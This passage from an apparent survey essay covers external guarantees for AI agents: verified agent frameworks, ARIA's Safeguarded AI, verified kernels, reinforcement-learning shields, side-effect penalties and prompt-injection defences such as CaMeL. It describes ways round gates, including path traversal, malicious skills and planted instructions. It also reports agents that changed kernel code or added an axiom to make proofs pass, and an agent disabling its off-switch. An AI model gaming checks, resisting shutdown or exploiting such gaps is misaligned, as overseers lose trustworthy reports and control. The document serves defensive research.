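The reply is that a world model must be true but need not be exact. To show that a virus cannot infect humans, for example, it would be enough to compare each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison would involve a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across, and none would require predicting a patient's symptoms. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too, because over-approximation usually rules out some safe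 cases.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a complete simulation would do, but it does not yet give a safe synthesiser. The comparison relies on a complete list of surface proteins and sound predictions of how proteins interact, and supporters agree that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only the danger of a virus entering a cell, while the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for DNA synthesis includes toxic chemicals as well as pathogens.

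Even perfect physics would leave gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They recommend that world models include their own uncertainty, and give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the policy safe for n steps according to the model, then

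probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in a million.

The weak point is the estimate of ε. An estimate made by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in ordinary use may be too low, because the system chooses the actions, and its search for a plan that passes the verifier may find one that passes only because the model is wrong. An error that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary steps could then occur in every plan the system proposes. An ε that is valid for any policy has to allow for this, while one measured in ordinary use leaves a residual obligation that the system's search does not select for the model's errors.

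A commenter on Dalrymple's post raised the same worry, writing that anything able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Dalrymple proposes verifying the policy against a wide set of world models, hoping that at least one will expose the trick. The trick may get through if the set is too narrow, but no useful policy will pass if it is too wide, as with the pedestrian who might step out anywhere. The commenter thought a toy example should be able to show a set of the right width, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and planned to demonstrate one.

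Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good world models must be possible if AI is dangerous, since a system that reliably carries out complicated plans must be able to predict their effects. This does not show that a model good enough for verification is possible, because an attacker needs accurate predictions only about the plan it carries out, whereas a verifier needs a model that is sound for every plan the system might propose. Unlike the attacker's model, the verifier's must also be one that people can understand and audit.

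The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring the system while it runs tests whether it is. This answers the criticism that nobody who really had a guarantee would need a monitor. If the monitor detects that the car is braking worse than predicted, it can hand control to a slower backup. This helps only if the deviation shows up before the damage is done and the system cannot influence what the sensors report.

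### What a £59 million programme decided to prove

The largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple directed it from its launch. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

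The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. That phase would have developed AI systems skilled at writing models and proofs, but general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to acquire most of those skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools that general-purpose AI would use.

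ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes and made cybersecurity the main focus. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service, but progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

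That admission weakens the answer about narrow deployments. Restricting a dangerous system to narrow, verified tasks protects the public only if no comparable system is available without those restrictions. This condition is complete mediation applied to a whole society, and no proof about one deployment can establish it. Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, likewise judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and infrastructure that are harder to attack.

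The earlier projects will run to completion, and one of them shows the kind of work that world models involve. To study how AI could improve the supply of medicines, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of the industry's processes. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test its tools.

In Ammann's thesis, many AI agents would do most of the searching for programs, proofs and certificates, and a small trusted checker would reject any that were wrong. As this takes fewer resources, she writes, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can review what a much larger number of agents produce.

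She also grants that how much AI can help with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A checker catches a false proof however the AI system produced it, but it does not catch a valid proof of the wrong statement. If an AI system drafts the car's world model and leaves out ice, the certificate will be valid and the car can still crash on ice. People may notice the gap, but the more of the world model AI writes, the more the guarantee depends on the AI system not leaving gaps that auditors would miss. Part of M therefore comes back as an assumption about the system that helped to write E.

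In cybersecurity, more of E describes things that people designed. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. The rule "no message gets through without a valid key" refers to messages and keys, which a computer can recognise exactly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already shown that formally verified software can resist determined attackers. In mid-2026 ARIA was inviting funding applications from teams that would build and verify critical components and from teams that would try to break them. Such a firewall could stop an intruder without a key, but it would not stop an operator with a valid key from sending a command that blacks out a city.

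## Machine-checked proofs about the software around the model

A gate is a program, so it enforces its rule only if its code does what its designers intended. If the programmer of a verified firewall forgets one case, the firewall may let in messages without a valid key. In the argument E, G, M ⊢ R, the description G of what the gate does has so far been a premise, but much of G can be proved with a machine-checked proof. People or AI systems write a proof that the program meets its specification, and proof-checking software verifies every step.

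Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a result of this kind about an agent framework, the software that asks a model for its next action, carries it out and returns the result. They believe it is the first such proof about an agent framework. (Related tools such as VeriGuard, AgentSpec and CaMeL apply formal methods to policy code, monitors or interpreters instead.)

### A model that could do anything

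The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of a type called Action. Because the verifier has no information about how the procedure picks a value, it accepts a claim about the framework only if the claim holds for every value. M is therefore empty, and the proof covers even a model that has studied the framework's source code and planned an attack, because that model must still return an Action.

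Testing could not cover every sequence of actions. With four types of action and 50 steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, even ignoring file names and other details. The proof covers them all by induction, showing that the rules hold at the start and that no step can break them.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a labelled transition system. It has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, a set of actions the model can return, and a set of boundary events, which are the effects the framework lets out into the world. A single step looks like this:

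s —(a / e)→ s′

When the model returns action a in state s, the framework emits event e and moves to state s′. If the framework refuses the action, e has no effect. Every state must have at least one possible step for every action, so the framework has a defined response to whatever the model returns.

A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true or false of each step. For example, a policy might require that if e runs a tool, that tool is on the allowlist. The requirement that every step obey Π is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

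The proof compares two transition systems, an abstract design D and a more detailed implementation I. It needs the design to obey its policy Π_D at every step, whatever sequence of actions the model returns. It also needs the implementation to refine the design, which means meeting three conditions:

- The starting states of I and D correspond.
- Whenever I and D are in corresponding states and I takes a step, D can take a step with the same action that emits a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state.
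- If D's step obeys Π_D, the matching step of I obeys Π_I, the implementation's own policy.

The soundness theorem's conclusion is that every step of the implementation obeys Π_I, whatever model drives it. For any run of the implementation, the starting states of the implementation and the design correspond, so the second condition gives a matching design step for each implementation step in turn. These matching steps form a run of the design driven by the same actions. The design obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so the third condition implies that the implementation obeys Π_I throughout its run.

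### What the proof covers in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework in which a workflow is a graph. Each node does some work and names an action, and the software follows the connection with that label to the next node. The verified interface has four types of action, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent reads files only inside a workspace folder.
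- It calls only tools on an allowlist.
- It stops after a fixed maximum number of steps.

Language models wrote most of the formal material. A pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the source code of a workflow and produced the specification, the transition systems and the proof. A model that can see the code might write a "requirement" that merely describes what the code already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the implementation from the step that writes the safety property.

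Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final verification. First, the Dafny text had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. The other two checks were meant to catch specifications that require too little of the software. The proof had to fail when the pipeline removed the substance of its central invariant, and fail again when a language model inserted a plausible mistake.

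Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times across two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny verified every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. They then had Dafny translate the verified code into Python. When they fed the Python code a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

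The result is real but small, and its value depends on exactly how the rules are worded. The theorem states the workspace rule as a condition that each file path starts with the workspace's name. If the workspace is /home/agent/work, the path /home/agent/work/../../boss/salaries.txt meets this condition. But each pair of dots means "go up one folder", so the path leads to /home/boss/salaries.txt. Unless some other part of the software resolves such paths before the check, the agent could read the salaries and the theorem would still hold.

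### A rule that held because its list was empty

The document-retrieval workflow exposed a failure that all three checks missed. Its sensitive action was reading a document, and the agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template for safety properties had a list of tool calls and an allowlist of tools, but no field for documents.

In the run that hid the implementation, the language model worked within the template by recording each document the agent read as a tool call. The rule "every tool call is on the allowlist" therefore served as "every document is on the approved list". Dafny proved that rule, which was not vacuous.

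In the run that revealed the implementation, the language model correctly classified reading a document as something other than a tool call, and it left the list of tool calls empty at every step. The rule was then vacuously true because there were no tool calls to check. Dafny accepted it, although nothing in the specification limited which documents the agent could read. The sabotage checks did not expose this problem because they damaged other parts of the proof, which the empty list did not affect.

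Moon and Varshney also propose checking that each list can contain something. That would catch this failure, but it would miss an effect if the template has no list for it and the language model doesn't invent a substitute. Hiding the implementation produced the better specification here, but two workflows are too few to tell whether it usually would.

### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base excludes the model but includes several other things, some of which the model can reach while the agent is running.

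| What must be true | How it could fail | Can the model cause the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy expresses what people want | A rule is missing or constrains nothing | No, but the model can exploit the gap |
| The proof relates states and events correctly | It treats a harmful event as a harmless one | No, but the model can exploit the gap |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler are correct | A bug lets a false proof through or mistranslates the code | Not while the agent is running |
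| The code that reads the model's output produces only valid actions | Malformed text triggers a bug | Possibly, since the model writes the text |
| Every effect passes through the interface | A flaw in Python, the operating system or a tool opens another route | Yes, if the model finds the route |

The last row is complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not establish it, so somebody has to ensure it by other means.

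Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because its premises concern ordinary code. This is right about the theorem, which already allows for every action, but less reassuring about effect exclusivity, which is as vulnerable to undiscovered flaws as a sandbox is. They give the example of Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a user gain full control of a machine and stayed hidden for nearly a decade, until April 2026. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, so that an agent that gets past one still has to get past the other.

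### Why a general shell leaves little to prove

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much the interface lets the model do. Suppose a purchasing agent can choose only one of 200 catalogue items and a quantity from 1 to 10. There are 2,000 possible orders, and if the most expensive item costs £50, no order can cost more than £500.

Now suppose the agent can also use a shell, which runs any command the agent types. If the shell is on the allowlist, the rule "the agent calls only permitted tools" still holds, and Dafny can still prove it. But a shell command can delete files, send email or contact another computer, so the rule excludes almost nothing. A stricter rule about what commands may do would require the gate to predict the effects of arbitrary programs, and no gate can do that in every case, for the reason Turing gave. Moon and Varshney conclude that a framework's designer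 largely decides how strong its guarantee can be by choosing which actions to offer.

An interface can also offer more routes to files and the network than it appears to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares an agent's model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the software that runs its tools to the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to memory, files and devices. On many operating systems, almost every read of stored data goes through a single kernel function, where the kernel can check it. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied have no equivalent. Users extend them with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes programs, and each skill can read files or reach the network in its own way.

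A malicious skill could even change the setting that determines where the computer looks for programs, so that the name of a trusted tool starts a different one. The gate would still allow the call because the name is permitted. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agent systems, and none withstood all the attacks. They recommend fixing the set of tools in advance, recording where each came from, checking the arguments of every call, and replacing unrestricted commands with narrow functions for writing files, using the network and handling passwords. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes going further and proving, before anyone installs a skill, that its programs stay within the permissions it declares.

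### Truthfulness and manipulation

Even a narrow interface usually must carry some free text. If an agent can send a message to a colleague, a proof can guarantee that the recipient is on an approved list and that the message has at most 500 characters, but not that the message is true, because that depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the framework. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method and leave these problems to research on the model itself.

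This exclusion affects other rules too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, with a proof that the gate's decisions match a logical definition of its rules about the order of events. In one example, a shop's agent reads a planted instruction and tries to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the charge. The agent then asks the customer, and the gate allows the corrected call. A proof can ensure that confirmation comes before the charge, but not that the agent described the charge honestly, so the customer is in the same position as the manager who approves requests that an agent wrote.

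### Proofs about the operating system underneath

Flaws like Copy Fail lie below the agent framework, so a stronger guarantee requires proofs about the kernel. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which is deliberately small and leaves most services to ordinary programs. Its developers used Isabelle, a system for writing and checking proofs, to prove that its code meets its specification and to prove security properties. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, as does Moon and Varshney's result.

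DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) used seL4 and other verified software in vehicles, including small drones and an unmanned helicopter, and hired a red team to attack them. In one test the red team started with control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer and could not break out to interfere with the flight. An agent with legitimate access to one part of a company's systems is in a similar position. The result is encouraging about isolation, but it shows only what one team could do in a limited time. It also provides no evidence about the harm an agent could do with the access it was given.

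Verified software is still rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Until recently, language models were little help with large systems. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which language models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), they failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

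A much larger proof followed in the autumn of 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel that resembles early Unix and was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proofs and supporting definitions, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, though the total includes generated files and proofs about other programs. It uncovered ten bugs, some of which could crash the kernel. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel's code, which also changed the machine code that the proofs describe, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

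One part of the proof applies Moon and Varshney's idea to a far wider interface, a program that can execute any sequence of processor instructions. After each instruction, either the program is still running with ordinary privileges and has touched only its own memory, or control has passed to the kernel at a place where the kernel is ready for it. By induction, no program can corrupt the kernel. The proof also had to cover an instruction that lets an ordinary program put the processor to sleep, which is safe because the kernel's timer wakes it.

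When an agent has a general shell, nobody can say in advance what its commands will do, but a verified kernel still limits what they can reach. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 that prevents a program from opening or deleting files or killing other programs. A sandboxed program can change only files that were already open when it started.

The program can still write to the screen, so it might imitate the system's own prompt and trick a user into entering a password there, even though the kernel remains intact. The theorem therefore does not cover what appears on the screen from the time an untrusted program starts until the machine restarts.

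The proof also does not guarantee that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot leak data to another. The lack of a guarantee against leaks matters for an agent that handles confidential files, since data can leak without any damage to the kernel. The proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared that description with a software emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip design. Such comparisons can reveal errors in the description but cannot rule them out.

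### Checking proofs that AI agents wrote

Rocq, the system that checks the proofs, rejects any invalid step, so people can trust the xv6 result without reading 1.6 million lines. They still have to read what the main theorem claims. Its definitions take up about 4,600 lines, plus a processor description of about 21,000 lines that Kaashoek and Zeldovich took from an existing standard.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had reason to read the agents' work carefully. One agent had to prove that the kernel allocates file records safely, but a bug elsewhere in the kernel made this false. The agent changed the kernel's code to make the proof go through instead of reporting the problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy. In another attempt, an agent added an axiom, which is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. An automatic report listing every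 axiom behind the main theorem exposed it. Both safeguards constrained the agents' environment and did not depend on the agents being honest.

Neither the proof checker nor the list of axioms revealed a third problem. The theorem that files survive a crash assumed that the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They discovered the problem near the end of the kernel proof, when they asked an agent to archive the documents for finished projects and it replied that this project wasn't finished.

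## Controlled experiments with constraints outside the model

A machine-checked proof can show that a gate never lets a forbidden payment through, but not how much useful work an agent can still do behind it. Researchers measure this by running the same agent with and without an external constraint and comparing how often it breaks the rule and how often it finishes its task. Someone also has to supply the facts the constraint relies on, by describing how the environment responds to actions or listing what the agent may do.

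Experiments with constraints outside the model are older than language-model agents. Many come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns a strategy that increases the reward. The program discovers that an action is bad by trying it, which is harmless in a video game but could wreck a machine in a factory.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

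Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a gate called a shield between the learner and its environment. The designers build it before training starts:

1. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.
2. They write an abstraction, a simplified description that covers every way the environment might respond to each action.
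3. Software combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. The environment chooses what happens next, the agent replies with an action, and the agent's side loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. The software marks every losing state. It then marks every state in which the environment could leave the agent with no action that avoids a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
5. While the agent runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

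One of their examples is a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add as much as 6 litres before it can close. From 93 litres the level could rise to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93. By the same reasoning, it keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. The learner can look for the cheapest way to heat the water within those limits.

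The shield assumes nothing about the learner, which may choose actions at random, so M is empty. But it relies heavily on the abstraction. The game counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent's side, so the guarantee has the form A → B, as in reactive synthesis. If a burst pipe drains 5 litres per second, the shield may let the tank run dry even if its logic is correct.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, and report the results mostly as learning curves:

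- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them without lingering on a bomb. The researchers supplied an exact description of each grid. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
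- In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented all violations and left the score about the same.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best strategy, but the shielded ones found it considerably sooner.

Enforcing safety did not lower the agents' scores in these tests, partly because crashes also hurt the score. The shields also had excellent information. In *Seaquest*, for example, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

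A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the learner may never have learned to act safely by itself. If the learner receives the reward for the safe substitute, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Even a learner punished for such proposals may still make some.

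### Shields that allow some risk

In many settings no action is completely safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a only if

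δ × v(a) ≤ the smallest v of any available action

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It limits an action's risk relative to that of the safest action, but does not cap the absolute risk. At δ = 0.5, for example, it allows risks of up to 2% if the safest action carries a 1% risk, and up to 80% if the safest action carries a 40% risk.

The value v(a) is also calculated as if the agent will choose the safest actions afterwards. Anyone who treats v(a) as the actual risk must assume that it will, which is a residual obligation. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They mention a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices instead, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

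Their main test was the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The researchers supplied the maze, and learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes and counting which way they turned. A program then calculated the risk of each move over the next ten steps. The learning method was the same with and without the shield, and the results cover 300 training games in each condition:

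| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

A game ended only when Pac-Man had eaten every dot or a ghost had caught him, so every loss counted as a violation. With one ghost, the shield cut violations from 96% of games to 16%. With four ghosts, it prevented no violations, although Pac-Man scored much better before being caught. Several ghosts can surround him slowly, and a shield that looks only ten steps ahead detects this too late. Looking further ahead would take more computing, and errors in the learned description of the ghosts would accumulate. Even at ten steps, the calculations for the largest maze took about six hours on a single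 processor.

In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. It succeeded in 16% of training runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight.

Later work addresses the assumption that the shield has an accurate description of the environment and perfect sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings to make dangerous actions less likely, instead of declaring each action safe or unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) looks for shields that guarantee a stated probability of safety. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical description that gives the probability of each result of each action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning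 MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from a learned description of the environment. This means the designers don't have to write one, but the guarantee depends on how well the training data covered the situations the agent will meet.

### Penalties for changing the world

A shield needs a list of what must not happen. Other researchers have tried to avoid writing that list by penalising an agent for any large change to its surroundings that its task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases. At each step the agent receives

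task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y quickly, smaller if it takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. For the current state s, the baseline state s′ and a world with N possible states z,

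d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

If the world has four states, all immediately reachable from the baseline, and the agent's action makes one permanently unreachable, d is 0.25.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it aside. On a scale where 0 means pushing the box into the corner and 1 means taking the best safe route, an agent without a penalty scored 0 and one with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, also scored 0. It gave both routes the maximum penalty because either push makes an exact return impossible.

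The researchers did not have to tell the agent that the corner was bad, but they used that knowledge to choose β. They tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which was hidden from the agent. A real designer who had such a measure could have trained the agent on it directly. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing. They say the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world because it compares every pair of states.

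Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For a set of auxiliary goals numbered i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

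penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward used in training = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets the penalty's weight and the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 of them, and in the test with the box, five were enough. Pushing the box into a corner interferes with so many goals that a random handful usually includes some of them.

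In one test, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch, and it could not reach its goal in time without doing so. The best result was for the agent to accept being switched off. An ordinarily trained agent disabled the switch. The full version of the new method left it alone, because staying on would have greatly changed the agent's ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, since staying on is a gain. A version without a simulator to look several steps ahead also disabled it, because the effect of doing so appears only later.

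Raising the weight λ also reduces the agent's reward for finishing the task. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing. At the usual setting of 0.67, the reward is 0.33, but when λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

Like a requirement, a penalty is written about the environment, but unlike a shield, it does not stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. It only changes the rewards during training, so the box is safe only if the agent has learned to avoid the corner and no other reward outweighs the penalty. M therefore contains almost the whole requirement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since moved a similar penalty outside the agent, into software that chooses among the actions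 the agent proposes.

### Separating the user's instructions from untrusted data

Few developers of language-model agents can describe an agent's environment as completely as they could describe a water tank. Most experiments with these agents instead use a policy that lists the calls the agent may make, which doesn't require predicting all their effects.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. It divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program of tool calls. The second extracts values, such as a date or an account number, from the untrusted material but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each call against a policy before making it.

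Suppose a user asks the system to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The program has no step that sends email, so the instruction has no effect. The invoice could also give a false account number, which the second model would extract like any other. But the software records that the number came from an untrusted document, so the policy can require that the number match an approved supplier or that the user confirm it.

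On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray also used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an agent without them, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the unprotected agent completed. Ray's stricter judge-based gate lost nearly three in ten of the tasks that its much weaker agent could otherwise complete. The agents and methods differed, so this is not a direct comparison, but it fits the theory that checking where a value came from blocks less of an agent's legitimate work than guessing what an action means.

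CaMeL's guarantee holds even if the second model is completely fooled, but it relies on the first model to write a program that matches the request. If the first model acted against its instructions, it could write a different program, and only the policy on each tool call could then block it. CaMeL also cannot keep a false statement in a document out of a summary the user asked for, because the statement changes no tool call.

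### Policy languages and generated checks

AgentSpec and Progent, also from 2025, keep the agent as a single component and check its actions as it works. An AgentSpec rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to run a command (the event) that would delete files outside the project folder (the condition), the software asks the user first (the response). Progent's rules define which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and these rules can change during a task.

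AgentSpec reports that its rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Progent reports reducing successful attacks on AgentDojo to about zero with little loss of completed tasks. The developers of each system ran its test themselves, using policies suited to the tasks.

Before the agent starts, VeriGuard has a language model turn the user's request and the safety requirements into a small program that decides whether an action is allowed. Tests and a formal verifier check the program against its specification, and the model revises it until no mismatches remain. During the task, the finished program checks each action. Verification removes many programming errors, but the specification also comes from a model's interpretation of what people want. A misinterpretation could go unnoticed, as it did when the list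 of tool calls in the PocketFlow proof was empty.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes two more recent systems. ceLLMate restricts browser agents by checking their network traffic. In testing, it blocked all 12 simulated attacks and increased running time by 7% to 15%. PCAS compiles a written policy into checks on an agent's actions, and raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. Uchibeke does not say how many legitimate tasks either system prevented.

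### A public contest against a payment gate

Uchibeke's own system, the Open Agent Passport, checks every tool call before it takes effect. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. The software refuses a call if the passport is inactive or does not list the capability the call needs, if no policy covers that capability, or if the call breaks one of the policy's rules. It also refuses calls when the checking service is unavailable. A check takes about 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. This delay hardly matters for an agent whose actions take seconds.

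To test the system, Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The model and the checking software were the same at every level of difficulty, and only the policy changed. At the easiest level, the policy allowed almost any transfer. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts at this level, and 588 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, including seven from an early phase before the software checked every call. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

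At the easiest level, the model's own judgement stopped only about a quarter of the attempts, so a company that relied on it would have lost money most of the time.

The zero at the hardest level is harder to interpret because Uchibeke describes the policy there in two ways. In one passage it has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would mean that the software refused every transfer regardless of what anyone said. The company could have got the same result by disconnecting the payment function. In another passage the policy allows transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would test whether the gate distinguishes permitted transfers from forbidden ones.

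The published totals fit the first description better. The software refused 2,419 calls, 1,911 at the hardest level and 508 at the others. It gave "unknown capability" as the reason for 1,453 refusals. Even if all 508 refusals at the easier levels were of that kind, the other 945 must have been at the hardest level. So at least about half of the refusals at that level were for something the passport did not list at all, rather than for a transfer to the wrong person or for too much money.

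The contest did not measure how many legitimate payments the agent could still make. Uchibeke also notes that participants chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed, and that the contest covered only banking. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system. He has promised a fuller account in a later paper.

The published version of the system also checks each call separately, so it would not detect a series of small transfers that together exceed a limit. A gate that keeps a running total would stop such a series, and a draft of the next version adds these totals.

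### Who writes the policy when the work is open-ended?

In all these experiments, whoever wrote the constraint already knew what the agent would be doing. Jansen and colleagues knew that the danger was a ghost, and someone writing a policy for AgentDojo can read the tasks and permit exactly the calls they require. An assistant in an ordinary office gets requests that nobody listed in advance, so its policy must either block some legitimate actions or be loose enough to allow some harmful ones.

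A policy that refuses even a small share of legitimate actions can block many long tasks. Suppose a policy permits 95% of the legitimate actions an assistant needs, and refusals are independent of each other. A task of five actions then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of finishing without a refusal, but a task of 20 actions has only a 36% chance. An employee who can approve exceptions would allow many of these tasks to finish, but would have more requests to read, and the agent would have more opportunities to influence the decisions through its wording. These problems would barely appear in a benchmark of short tasks with a well-fitted policy.

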